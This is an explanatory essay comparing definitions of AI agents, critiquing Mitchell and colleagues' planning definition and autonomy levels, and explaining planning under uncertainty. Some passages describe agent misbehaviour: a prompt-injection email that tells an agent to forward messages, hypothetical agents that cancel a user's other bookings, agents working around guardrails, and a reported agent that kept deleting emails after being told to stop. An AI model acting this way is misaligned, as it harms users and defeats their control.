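# How AI agents are defined, and which risks follow from defining them as planners in uncertain environments

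## What has "AI agent" meant, and why do the definitions conflict?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals by acting in an environment, such as a web browser, a company's files or a factory floor. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for about fifty years. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper on "actors", programs that play a role on cue. Most people met the word much later, after a few open-source projects, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, added software to large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) in 2023 so that a model could browse the web or run code itself. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, judged those early versions too error-prone for practical use, but the large AI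 companies now sell their own agents.

People still disagree about what a system needs, beyond goals and actions, to count as an AI agent. This matters for risk because anyone looking for the dangers of agents starts from some idea of what an agent is.

### How a language-model agent books a trip

Suppose a user asks a system to book a trip to Lisbon, arriving before a meeting at nine on Thursday, flying home on Friday and spending no more than 600 euros. That request is the goal. The environment is everything the system can read or change, such as airline and hotel sites and the user's calendar and mailbox. A plan is a course of action meant to reach the goal. Here, the system might plan to check the calendar, find flights, find a hotel near the meeting, pay, and send the user the details.

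A language model can write such a plan but can't carry out any of it alone, because it only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions it can call. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a guide for developers, explains how a call works. The developer lists the available functions and the details each one needs, such as two cities and a date for a flight search. The model can then produce a call to one of these functions, with the details filled in, instead of an ordinary answer. Other software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model generates its next output from that longer text.

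The software around the model goes by the name of scaffold. It supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which all this happens. On the Lisbon trip the loop might run as follows. The model calls the calendar tool, and the result shows that the user is free from six on Wednesday evening. It calls the flight search for Thursday morning and gets nothing that lands before nine, so it searches Wednesday night and finds a return fare of 210 euros. It calls the payment tool. The airline's site answers that the fare has gone and the next one costs 340. That leaves 260 euros for two nights in a hotel instead of 390, and the model must now search for somewhere cheaper or stop and ask the user. The loop ends when the trip is booked, when the model hands a question back, or when the scaffold hits some limit on time or money. ("Choose" and similar words describe only this mechanism, in which the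 model's output settles which function runs next. They imply nothing about an inner life.)

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In its example, Anthropic's model Claude files the receipts from a trip, finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic splits an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. It uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails the model works under, whereas people who test agents often use the word for the whole scaffold.

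Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or approval. The same model with the same tools can have very different autonomy, depending on whether the user wants to approve every payment or hear nothing until the tickets arrive.

The field's best-known textbook uses "autonomous" in another sense. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and mention the "no human in control" sense only in a footnote. Their example of something that lacks autonomy is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. By this definition, a booking script that runs unattended every night in a fixed order has hardly any autonomy, although it is highly autonomous in the ordinary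 sense.

### The definitions of the 1990s

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them through effectors, such as hands, motors or text on a screen. The definition is deliberately very broad. They treat a clock as a simple agent that perceives nothing and always does the right thing. The goal need not exist inside the system, since it may only be the standard an observer uses to judge the design. They present the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that displays 4 on receiving "2 + 2 =", though doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

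Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, wanted a tighter definition. They report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. This did not worry them much, because they thought people building useful things could do without agreed terminology. But they warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse.

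Their answer was to separate two usages. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals

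The stronger notion adds concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings recognized that these concepts are easy to apply absurdly. They borrow the example of a light switch, which one can consistently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits the switch's behavior, but it is useless because we already have a simpler account of how a switch works. They argue that mental vocabulary is justified only for systems too complex for a mechanical account to be practical.

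Their paper opens with an imagined digital assistant that notices an email accepting its user's conference paper and, without being asked, looks up the cheapest and most convenient ways to get to the conference. The Lisbon agent is similar but waits for a request before acting, so a strict reader of the weak notion could say it falls short on initiative.

A year later, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, criticized Russell and Norvig's wording as too broad. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then taking input counts as sensing, producing output counts as acting, and every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment and to sense it and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't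 normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watched a person type and made corrections on the fly might pass. A thermostat passes, which Franklin and Graesser admit is strange but accept in order to have a definition at all.

Definitions differ even within one author's work. In 1995, Wooldridge included reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability in the weak notion of an agent. *Intelligent Agents*, his 1999 textbook chapter, requires only that an agent act autonomously in an environment to meet its design objectives, and gives a thermostat as an example. In the chapter, the three earlier properties are what make an agent *intelligent*.

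### What the companies mean

Current industry definitions assume a language model and mostly describe what developers have built around it. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use to accomplish a task, rather than following a fixed script. LangChain, which makes software for building language-model applications, instead calls a system an agent if a language model decides the application's "control flow" (which step runs next), in the wording that Bent quotes.

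OpenAI has defined agents in several ways. *Building agents* describes a system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools "to take action on the user's behalf". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes the company as saying that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which adds independence and omits guardrails. OpenAI's developer documentation describes agents as able to plan as well as complete tasks using tools. The programmer Willison (2025), who collects such definitions, found another in a press pack and complained that the company was making the term more confusing.

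Willison had some reason to be annoyed. In May 2025 he heard an Anthropic speaker define agents as "models using tools in a loop", and by September he thought engineers might have settled on that wording, with "to achieve a goal" added. The definition describes the Lisbon agent well, but it was too early to expect consensus. A year later, Lassiter and Bent still found no widely accepted definition, and they cite a 2026 textbook and a 2026 research article that characterise agents quite differently.

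These definitions classify some simple programs differently, even though their wording is similar. For example, a program might use a language model to read a traveller's dates from an email and then ordinary code to book the first available flight, always in that order. Under OpenAI's guide, a system that connects to other systems and acts on the user's input is an agent, so this program qualifies. It doesn't qualify under Anthropic's definition, because it follows a script. Another program might use a model to read a customer's message and pick one of two pre-written procedures. LangChain's definition seems to cover this program because the model decides the control flow, but the program has no loop and the model directs very little.

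### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

The table below compares what each definition counts as an agent. The chatbot answers questions and has no tools. The coding agent receives a bug report, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Franklin and Graesser give their own verdict on the thermostat, and OpenAI gives its own on the chatbot. The other verdicts are inferred from the wording of the definitions, which supports some more clearly than others.

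| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | Yes, if working on request counts as initiative |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI, developer guide | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| LangChain, quoted by Bent | No | No | Yes |

The coding agent counts as an agent under nearly every definition, but the chatbot is harder to classify. Russell and Norvig explicitly include programs whose whole environment is keyboard input and characters on a screen. On Franklin and Graesser's tests, a chatbot does affect what it senses later, since its answer shapes what the user types next, but between messages it sits idle, like the payroll program.

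Even those who exclude the chatbot do so for different reasons, so they may disagree about a chatbot that can search the web. It uses a tool, possibly many times in a row, so it fits the "tools in a loop" wording. Bent would probably still exclude it, because she requires a lasting and measurable effect on the environment and a search changes nothing in the world. Her other minimum requirements are goals that the system pursues through multi-step planning and an awareness of state that persists between interactions.

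Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and this still seems to explain most of why the question hasn't been settled in thirty years. Bent points to two papers from one AI conference that both centre on agents. One arranges language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains agents by trial and error at tasks like hide and seek. A single list of properties is unlikely to fit both. The definitions also serve different purposes. Russell and Norvig wanted a way to analyse any system, Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs, and OpenAI's guide is meant to help developers build agents. Wooldridge adds that learning is essential in some applications and unwelcome in others, so even a sensible property can be wrong as a general requirement.

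Some researchers have stopped trying to separate agents from non-agents and instead grade systems by how agent-like they are. Others examine the causes of a system's behaviour. In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues proposed defining agents by the plans they can make.

Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go, which the study calls "prompt gambling". Conflicting definitions may have contributed, but blaming them is a bit of a stretch, since a product can confuse its users whatever it is called. The definitions affect risk analysis more directly, because people will worry about bad advice if they have a chatbot in mind and about the credit card if they have the Lisbon agent in mind.

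### Safety, security and reliability

Safety, security and reliability are often confused in discussions of AI agents. A safety risk is the risk that a system does harm while pursuing its task, with no attacker involved. A security risk is the risk that an attacker makes the system act against its user or operator. Reliability is the extent to which a system performs as intended, both on repeated attempts and when conditions change.

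On the Lisbon trip, a safety failure might be an agent that cancels the user's reservation for another trip to free up money for this one. The agent stays within budget, and nobody has attacked it. Anthropic describes this kind of risk as misreading what users intend and taking actions with unintended consequences. It separately discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. A hotel listing could also contain hidden instructions.

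Toner and colleagues give a small example of the reliability problem. They asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it got both the book and the branch wrong. In two earlier attempts, it had once reserved the correct book at the wrong branch and once got both right. The errors caused no serious harm. These results are from 2024 and are no guide to what agents can do now, but they illustrate how the same system can produce a different outcome each time it attempts the same task.

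An agent can also be both reliable and unsafe. Suppose it always holds refundable seats on five flights while it compares prices, then releases four. The user gets the right trip every time, but other travellers find the flights full.

One failure can belong under more than one heading because the terms describe different aspects of it. Safety and security risks both involve harm, but a security risk involves an adversary who causes it. Reliability is how consistently the system does its job, whatever the cause of a failure or the damage it does. Suppose an agent sometimes reads 5/11 as the fifth of November and sometimes as the eleventh of May. This is a reliability failure even before it does any harm. It becomes a safety failure when the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, and a security vulnerability if a fraudulent seller writes listings to exploit it. Fixing the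 date format addresses all three problems, but if a developer only screens web pages for hidden instructions, the agent can still misread the date and buy the wrong ticket.

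## What does it mean to define an agent by the plans it makes?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues needed a definition to argue about which agents were too dangerous, so they reviewed agent products, platforms for building agents and older research. They found definitions that varied in precision and in whether they centred on the person, the computer system or the workflow. Some didn't separate autonomous systems from automatic ones. They wrote their own definition to bring these views together for their research.

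The paper's definition differs from most of those it quotes. An appendix lists more than twenty, from Russell and Norvig's to the summary that Google's Gemini produced for the search "what is an ai agent". Only three mention planning, and all three also have the system do something beyond planning. Most of them share a weaker feature, the ability to take at least one step without input from a user. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a companion post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes the autonomy of recent agents in the same way.

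Mitchell and colleagues seem to have chosen planning because they regard it as a fundamental shift in software. Ordinary programs perform actions that someone defined in advance, whereas many recent agents can analyse a new situation and take actions that nobody defined. This matters for risk because if a system works out its own procedure for booking, for example, nobody can list beforehand everything it might do, and the procedure may be different next time. A developer who writes a fixed booking procedure can make that list by reading the code.

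### The definition phrase by phrase

The phrase "computer software systems" excludes people, animals and purely mechanical devices, though the software that drives a robot can still be an agent. Several of the industry definitions require a language model, which this phrase does not. They therefore exclude older planning programs that this definition could include, and they may look dated if developers move on to another technology.

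"Capable of" makes the test one of ability. A coding agent hardly needs a plan to fix a spelling mistake, but it's still an agent because it could plan a bigger repair. By the same reasoning, a shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds all day is an agent if it could plan a house move when a customer asked, even if its owner doesn't think of it as one. Counting such systems is reasonable if the aim is to find risks, since an unusual request or an attacker can bring out an ability the owner never meant to use. But it makes agents hard to identify, because a system's ordinary work may never show whether it can plan. The phrase also sets no minimum quality, so a system that always produces hopeless plans presumably still counts as an agent.

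The phrase "context-specific plans" is central to the definition, but the paper never defines "plan". *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) attributes a helpful definition to McDermott (1992), in which a plan is the part of a robot's program whose future execution the robot reasons about explicitly. A washing machine runs through a series of steps without reasoning about the later ones, so the series isn't a plan in this sense. "Context-specific" adds that the plan must fit the situation. The Lisbon agent meets this requirement when it finds that the user is free on Wednesday evening and builds the trip around a late flight. A travel site that pastes the user's dates into a standard itinerary barely meets it, if at all, and the definition sets no threshold for when filling in a template counts as planning.

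An environment is non-deterministic if the same action in the same situation can have more than one outcome, as when a payment request goes through on one attempt and times out on the next. In an early version of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use "non-deterministic environments" in both the introduction and the definition. In the third version, they write "previously unspecified environments" in the introduction. The definition appears later in the paper, in a separate sentence, so the new wording in the introduction doesn't show that they changed the definition.

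The two phrases mean different things. Backgammon is non-deterministic because of the dice, but a programmer can specify the rules, the legal positions and the odds of every roll before the game starts. A building whose layout never changes could be completely deterministic, but it would be an unspecified environment for a delivery robot without a floor plan. Jia (2026), who works on language-model agents that plan tasks for robots, lists fixed outcomes and complete prior knowledge as separate limits of classic planning software. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2024) studied a further difficulty, which arises when the environment changes after an agent has a good model of it. Their HYDRA framework is designed to detect the change, work out what is different and adapt the model. A backgammon agent doesn't need to do this after an unlucky roll, because its model already allowed for that roll.

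"Previously unspecified" arguably fits the paper's argument better, because a developer can test an agent against a fair sample of dice rolls but can't write test cases for conditions nobody has thought of. But "non-deterministic" has a standard technical meaning, while almost any environment is unspecified in some detail.

### Acting, goals and learning

The definition doesn't mention acting, so taken literally it covers a system that only writes a plan and hands it to a person. Mitchell and colleagues probably mean to include acting, because they say recent agents share the ability to break a goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. In their example, a user asks for help writing a great paper about AI agents for ICML, a machine-learning conference. An ideal agent would find highly cited ICML papers, look up information about agents and write an outline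 based on both.

Leaving out goals is less serious, since a plan must have a goal. But the definition doesn't specify whose goal it is, whereas Franklin and Graesser wanted an agent to pursue its own agenda. Willison, whose preferred wording includes both tools and goals, considered specifying that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because developers already build systems in which one language model sets the goal for another.

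Leaving learning out of the definition seems right, because a language model can plan for a new situation using what is in its conversation, even if its parameters never change after release. Mitchell and colleagues treat adaptability as one of several features, along with proactivity and personalization, that agents can have to different degrees.

They also avoid the word "agency" as far as they can. Philosophers commonly explain agency in terms of beliefs, desires and the capacity to act for reasons, and nobody has shown that AI systems have these mental states. McDermott's sense of "plan" only requires a program that works out its own later steps, although the word might seem to imply mental states too.

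### Five test cases

A basic thermostat makes no plan, so it isn't an agent under the planning definition. This departs from the broad view in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Russell has since repeated to Scientific American. The planning definition also excludes a water clock from about 250 BCE that Mitchell and colleagues describe as an early precursor to artificial agents. The clock had a regulator that kept its flow constant. Smart thermostats are a less clear case. One that learns when a house is usually empty, and starts to warm it half an hour before the family gets home, has arguably worked out a plan for that household. The paper's appendix calls smart thermostats AI agents.

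A typical chess engine creates context-specific plans, because it searches through sequences of moves from the current position and plays the first move of the best one. Whether its environment is non-deterministic depends on what counts as the outcome of a move. A given move always has the same immediate effect on the board, but if the outcome includes the opponent's reply, the same move can have many outcomes and the engine qualifies as an agent. This reading seems more natural, since the opponent's replies are most of what the engine has to plan for.

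A fixed workflow that always books the first available flight isn't an agent under this definition, because a programmer wrote the plan. This is true even though airlines' websites may respond unpredictably.

A chatbot that writes an itinerary is the most awkward case for this definition. Suppose a chatbot with no tools takes a user's meeting time and budget and returns a sensible schedule for three days in Lisbon. The schedule is a context-specific plan, and it is meant for a non-deterministic environment, since trains may run late and restaurants may be full. If "environment" refers to the chat instead, users don't reply predictably either. On the wording alone, then, the chatbot is an agent. Mitchell and colleagues probably don't want this result, since they write in an appendix that a chat-based agent, unlike a chatbot, can operate outside the chat application. They could exclude the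 chatbot by changing "creating" to "creating and carrying out".

A coding agent most clearly fits the definition, because it works out which files to look at and changes its approach when a test fails. It would still fit if it ran on a sealed test machine whose environment was deterministic, with every command giving the same result every time. The definition depends only on what the system is capable of, and the same agent could also work on a live network.

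### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They adapted a five-level scale from a blog post that introduced smolagents, a Hugging Face library for building agents. The last column of this table applies each level to the Lisbon trip.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | People control everything | The program prints the model's summary of some hotel reviews |
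| Router | Determines the basic flow of the program | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run | The model sorts a request into "flight" or "hotel", and ordinary code does the rest |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | People decide what functions run; the system decides how | The model fills in the cities and dates for a flight search |
| Multi-step agent | Controls whether the program continues and what it does next | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how | The model searches for flights, pays, and looks for a cheaper hotel when the fare goes up |
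| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | The system controls everything | The model has no tool for one airline's site, so it writes and runs a program that books there |

They say that further along this scale, users give less input and developers write less of the code. They conclude that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people give up.

These two changes often go together, but they don't have to. A multi-step agent is at the same level whether or not the user must approve its payments. Even at the top level, a person could read each new program before it runs. The software engineer Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, likewise found that agents' capabilities don't fit on a single scale.

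### Fourteen values and three patterns of risk

To work out how risk changes with autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about what agents can do and what good or harm might result, drawing on industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They grouped the claims under fourteen values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. They then considered how giving a system more control affects each value.

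Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model can produce false information even if the program only prints its answer. For other values, more autonomy can either help or harm. As an agent takes on more kinds of tasks, it saves people more time if it is accurate, but makes more errors and slows them down if it is not.

The third pattern is amplified risk, which grows with autonomy. Privacy, safety and security fit this pattern, but a value can fit more than one. For example, even a simple chatbot can seem human enough for someone to depend on it too much, and the paper rates this risk as both inherent and amplified.

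Safety is the most important part of the argument, and the paper gives two main reasons to expect it to get worse. Operations that look safe individually could combine in harmful ways, and an agent might come up with a process that gets around a guardrail. People set guardrails for the processes they have in mind, but a more autonomous agent can create more processes they didn't think of.

The discussion of security gives the clearest reason to treat the top level as special. At the other four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. A top-level agent writes and runs new code, so it might create a breach that the developers didn't foresee.

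The analysis by Mitchell and colleagues is a conceptual review. They didn't run agents at different levels of autonomy and compare the damage. They judged how risks would change, based partly on what companies and journalists had written about agents. A review like this is a good way to find out what might go wrong, but it can't show how likely the harm is, or how much worse a fully autonomous agent would be than a multi-step one. The word "reveals" in their abstract makes the claim that risks to people increase with autonomy sound more like a measurement than it is.

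The ratings aren't entirely consistent either. A table in the appendix describes the outputs of a simple processor, the lowest level, as completely predictable for a given input, but the main text counts inconsistency among the inherent risks, which are supposed to exist at every level. The main text is closer to the truth, because many language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The table's error makes the lowest level look safer than it is, and so exaggerates how much it differs from the levels above.

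### Does the conclusion follow?

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the top level, full autonomy. They argue that risks rise as people give up control, and that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control altogether. They find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They want developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways to override agents and find methods to verify that agents stay within their limits.

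Planning plays a small part in this argument. The levels rank systems by how much the model controls the program's flow, which can differ from how much it plans. A chatbot that writes a detailed itinerary is a simple processor, because the program just prints its output. A router is one level higher, even if it only sorts customers' emails into two piles.

Many simple processors don't seem to meet the definition. A program that summarizes hotel reviews creates no plan, but the paper still calls simple processors the most basic level of AI agent. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that prompting a model once clearly isn't an agent. The mismatch probably arose because the scale came from people who build software with language models, and they didn't need it to match a definition based on planning. Someone could accept either the planning definition or the conclusion and reject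 the other.

Planning matters more to the paper's point that harmless operations can cause harm when combined. The danger arises when a system puts steps together in an order nobody has checked, which a multi-step agent can do without writing any code.

It's also unclear which systems count as fully autonomous. The table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code, which coding agents routinely do, for example when they write and run a test. In the introduction, however, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that can change files only in one folder and has no internet access doesn't meet this stricter requirement as long as those limits hold.

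On the looser version, the paper implies that developers should stop making a very common kind of product, including agents that only fix bugs on a spare computer. On the stricter version, it opposes only systems that can get past the limits people set for them. This is much easier to accept, but it leaves open which limits are good enough. According to a digest of *Thoughtworks Technology Radar Vol. 34*, a review of software practice, development teams are investing in written specifications, compilers, automated tests and code review to keep coding agents "on a leash". These controls mainly catch bad code. They don't necessarily stop the code from reaching a company's customer database, so a team could use all of them and still have few of the constraints that matter most here.

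The levels also don't account for what an agent has access to. A coding agent might be able to write whatever it likes, but only on a test machine with no network connection and nothing valuable on it. A multi-step agent that can't write code but can transfer money from someone's bank account is lower on the scale, and it could easily do more harm. The paper warns that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. It discusses this under flexibility, as a risk that increases with autonomy, although the immediate problem is the connection to the account.

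United Nations University describes a case in which a security researcher at Meta asked an OpenClaw agent to handle an email inbox. By her account, the agent started to delete messages and didn't stop when she told it to. An agent with access to a mailbox can delete email with an ordinary tool call. One person's report can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that an agent can escape its user's control without writing new code.

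Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they are comparing systems with the same access. If two agents can both reach the bank account, the one that can also write and run its own code has more ways to misuse it, and its developers will find it harder to block them all. This argument probably holds despite the objection, but it supports only the narrower claim that writing code adds risk when everything else is equal. Deciding which of two real systems is more dangerous also requires knowing what each can reach and whether its actions can be undone.

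Even the paper's most vivid example is about access. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and realized it was a false alarm. The computers gave a wrong reading without planning anything or writing any code, and the danger came from what might have happened if nobody had checked it. The example is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of catastrophic decisions, but it applies to the simplest systems as much as to fully autonomous agents.

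### Alternative views

Mitchell and colleagues consider two alternatives to their position. One is to talk about AI agents without dividing them into levels, as most researchers and marketing departments do. They reply that this has left people confused about what an agent is, and that levels let people single out full autonomy as the problem. This is a fair defence of having levels, though it doesn't show that these five are the right ones.

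The other alternative is to support full autonomy. Some researchers think that building complete autonomous agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI systems could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be fully autonomous if anyone achieves it, and hope it would help with problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control, even over AGI. They don't really explain why AGI could bring the same benefits if people kept some control. If the people who expect AGI to be autonomous by nature are right, the choice is between accepting full autonomy and giving up AGI.

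The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also stronger than the paper's analysis supports. The appendix lists complete automation of complex processes as a benefit at the top level, and the section on sustainability suggests that more autonomous agents might find new solutions to environmental problems. A more accurate claim would be that the benefits don't justify the risks, or that a semi-autonomous system could provide most of them. Either claim would need a comparison of fully autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which the paper doesn't make.

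*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gives twelve arguments for a similar conclusion and discusses counterarguments. Its reasons include existential threat, bias and the possibility that AI will sidestep human control. These are further reasons to worry about full autonomy, but they don't settle whether writing code is the right threshold for it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the paper as an example of how seriously researchers take the risks, but it treats autonomy as something a developer can choose separately from the system's capabilities. For example, a developer could take a model that can write and run any program and require a person to approve each one. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy by what a system can do, so whether their objection still applies depends on whether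 the system could run a program without waiting for approval.

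## How does planning under uncertainty work?

Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies how a computer can work out which actions will reach a goal. It is much older than language-model agents, and it has fairly exact meanings for "plan" and "non-deterministic", the two terms the planning definition relies on most. A planning program uses a model of its environment that lists the states the environment can be in, the actions available in each state, and the states each action can lead to. A state describes everything that matters to the task. On the Lisbon trip, it would include which flights have seats, what the user has paid and how much of the 600 euros is left.

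### What can be uncertain

In a deterministic environment, a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, but in a non-deterministic one it can lead to different states. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) gives the example of a system trying to park a container in a harbour. The container may end up in either of two parking areas or in a transit area, depending on which areas have room. Someone with a live map of the harbour might be able to predict the result, but the planner doesn't have one. Ghallab and colleagues therefore suggest it can be useful to treat an outcome as non-deterministic whenever it depends on something the system doesn't know.

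A stochastic model adds a probability to each outcome, such as a 70% chance that a flight has a seat. The planning definition presumably covers stochastic environments too, but in planning theory a "non-deterministic model" usually means one without probabilities. Leaving probabilities out can be sensible because, as Ghallab and colleagues point out, people often lack the data to estimate them, and planning with poor estimates can produce misleading results. In safety-critical work, a rare failure may also need a plan as much as a common one does, and they give power failures on aircraft and failed bank transactions as examples.

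Partial observability is a separate problem, in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment and must infer it. A combination lock is deterministic, but someone who doesn't know the combination still can't tell which numbers will open it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that faces both problems as it moves around an office building. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. Similarly, if an airline's payment page times out, a software agent may not know whether the airline took the money.

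### Sequences, branches and policies

The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as booking a particular flight, booking a particular hotel, and sending the user the details. A sequence is enough when the planner knows the starting state and every action is deterministic, because nothing the agent sees along the way could change what it should do. A few sequences work even under uncertainty, and *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri) presents a method for finding them. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is in a corridor can reach the west end by driving west far enough to cover the corridor's full length, if pushing against the wall does no harm.

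Most uncertain tasks need a plan with branches, in which the next action depends on what the agent has observed. For instance, the agent might try to book a flight, and book a train if the flight is full. These plans grow quickly. If each action can have two results, a complete plan for ten steps contains 1,023 actions. With ten possible results per action, it contains more than a billion.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, or for every history of observations if it can't see the state. A branching plan usually starts from one situation and covers what could follow within a limited number of steps. A policy can also cover other starting points, and it can repeat an action indefinitely, as in "if the payment hasn't gone through, try again". A program that computes each action as needed also has a policy, even if nobody has written it out as a table.

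An agent that runs in a loop can act after planning only part of the way to the goal, which Ghallab and colleagues call planning with a "receding horizon". This saves a lot of computation and lets the agent respond to surprises, but it can also leave the agent in a position from which it can't reach the goal. This would happen to the Lisbon agent if it spent 560 euros on a non-refundable flight before looking at hotels.

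### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

When actions can have several outcomes, people can mean different things by saying that a plan works. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish these cases:

- a weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal
- a strong plan guarantees that the agent will reach the goal, whichever outcomes occur
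- a strong cyclic plan relies on trial and error: the agent may repeat itself, but it always has a possible way to finish, and whenever it finishes it has reached the goal

Trying to buy the last cheap seat on a flight is a weak plan if the agent has no alternative. It becomes a strong plan if the agent can fall back on a train that always runs and never fills up.

*AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of breaking a coconut to explain why strong cyclic plans are necessary. Any hit may fail to break the coconut, so no fixed number of hits is certain to be enough. But if each hit works half the time, the chance that the coconut is still unbroken after ten hits is only about one in a thousand.

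The guarantee depends on an assumption of fairness, which means that every possible outcome of an action will eventually occur if the agent keeps repeating it. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of an electrical device with an unreliable power button. Pressing the button repeatedly will eventually turn the device on if the button works some of the time, but not if it is completely broken. Strong planning doesn't assume fairness. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) explains that strong planning treats the environment as an adversary that could produce the worst outcome every time. The paper's planner lets a developer combine the two assumptions. For example, the developer of an AI travel agent might treat time-outs as fair and a stranger's replies as adversarial.

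These guarantees also assume that the agent can see the state after each action. Suppose the agent retries a payment until it gets a confirmation. If the airline takes the money but the confirmation gets lost, the user pays twice.

The word "safe" has a narrow meaning in this literature. Ghallab and colleagues call a policy safe if the agent can still reach the goal from every state the policy may lead to. By this standard, a policy that cancels the user's other trips to pay for this one can be safe, as long as it always ends with the right booking.

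### Tracking a hidden state

Kaelbling and colleagues model actions with uncertain effects and an agent with imperfect senses as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They took the idea from operations research. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
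- Ω, the set of observations the agent can make
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's task is to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Because the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every state. After it takes action a and observes o, it calculates its new belief in each state s′ as follows:

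b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum, Σₛ, adds up the probabilities of all the ways the agent could have reached s′ from the states it might have been in, which gives the probability of being in s′ after the action. The agent multiplies this by the probability of making the observation in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that its new beliefs add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, with an extra step because the agent's action may have changed the state.

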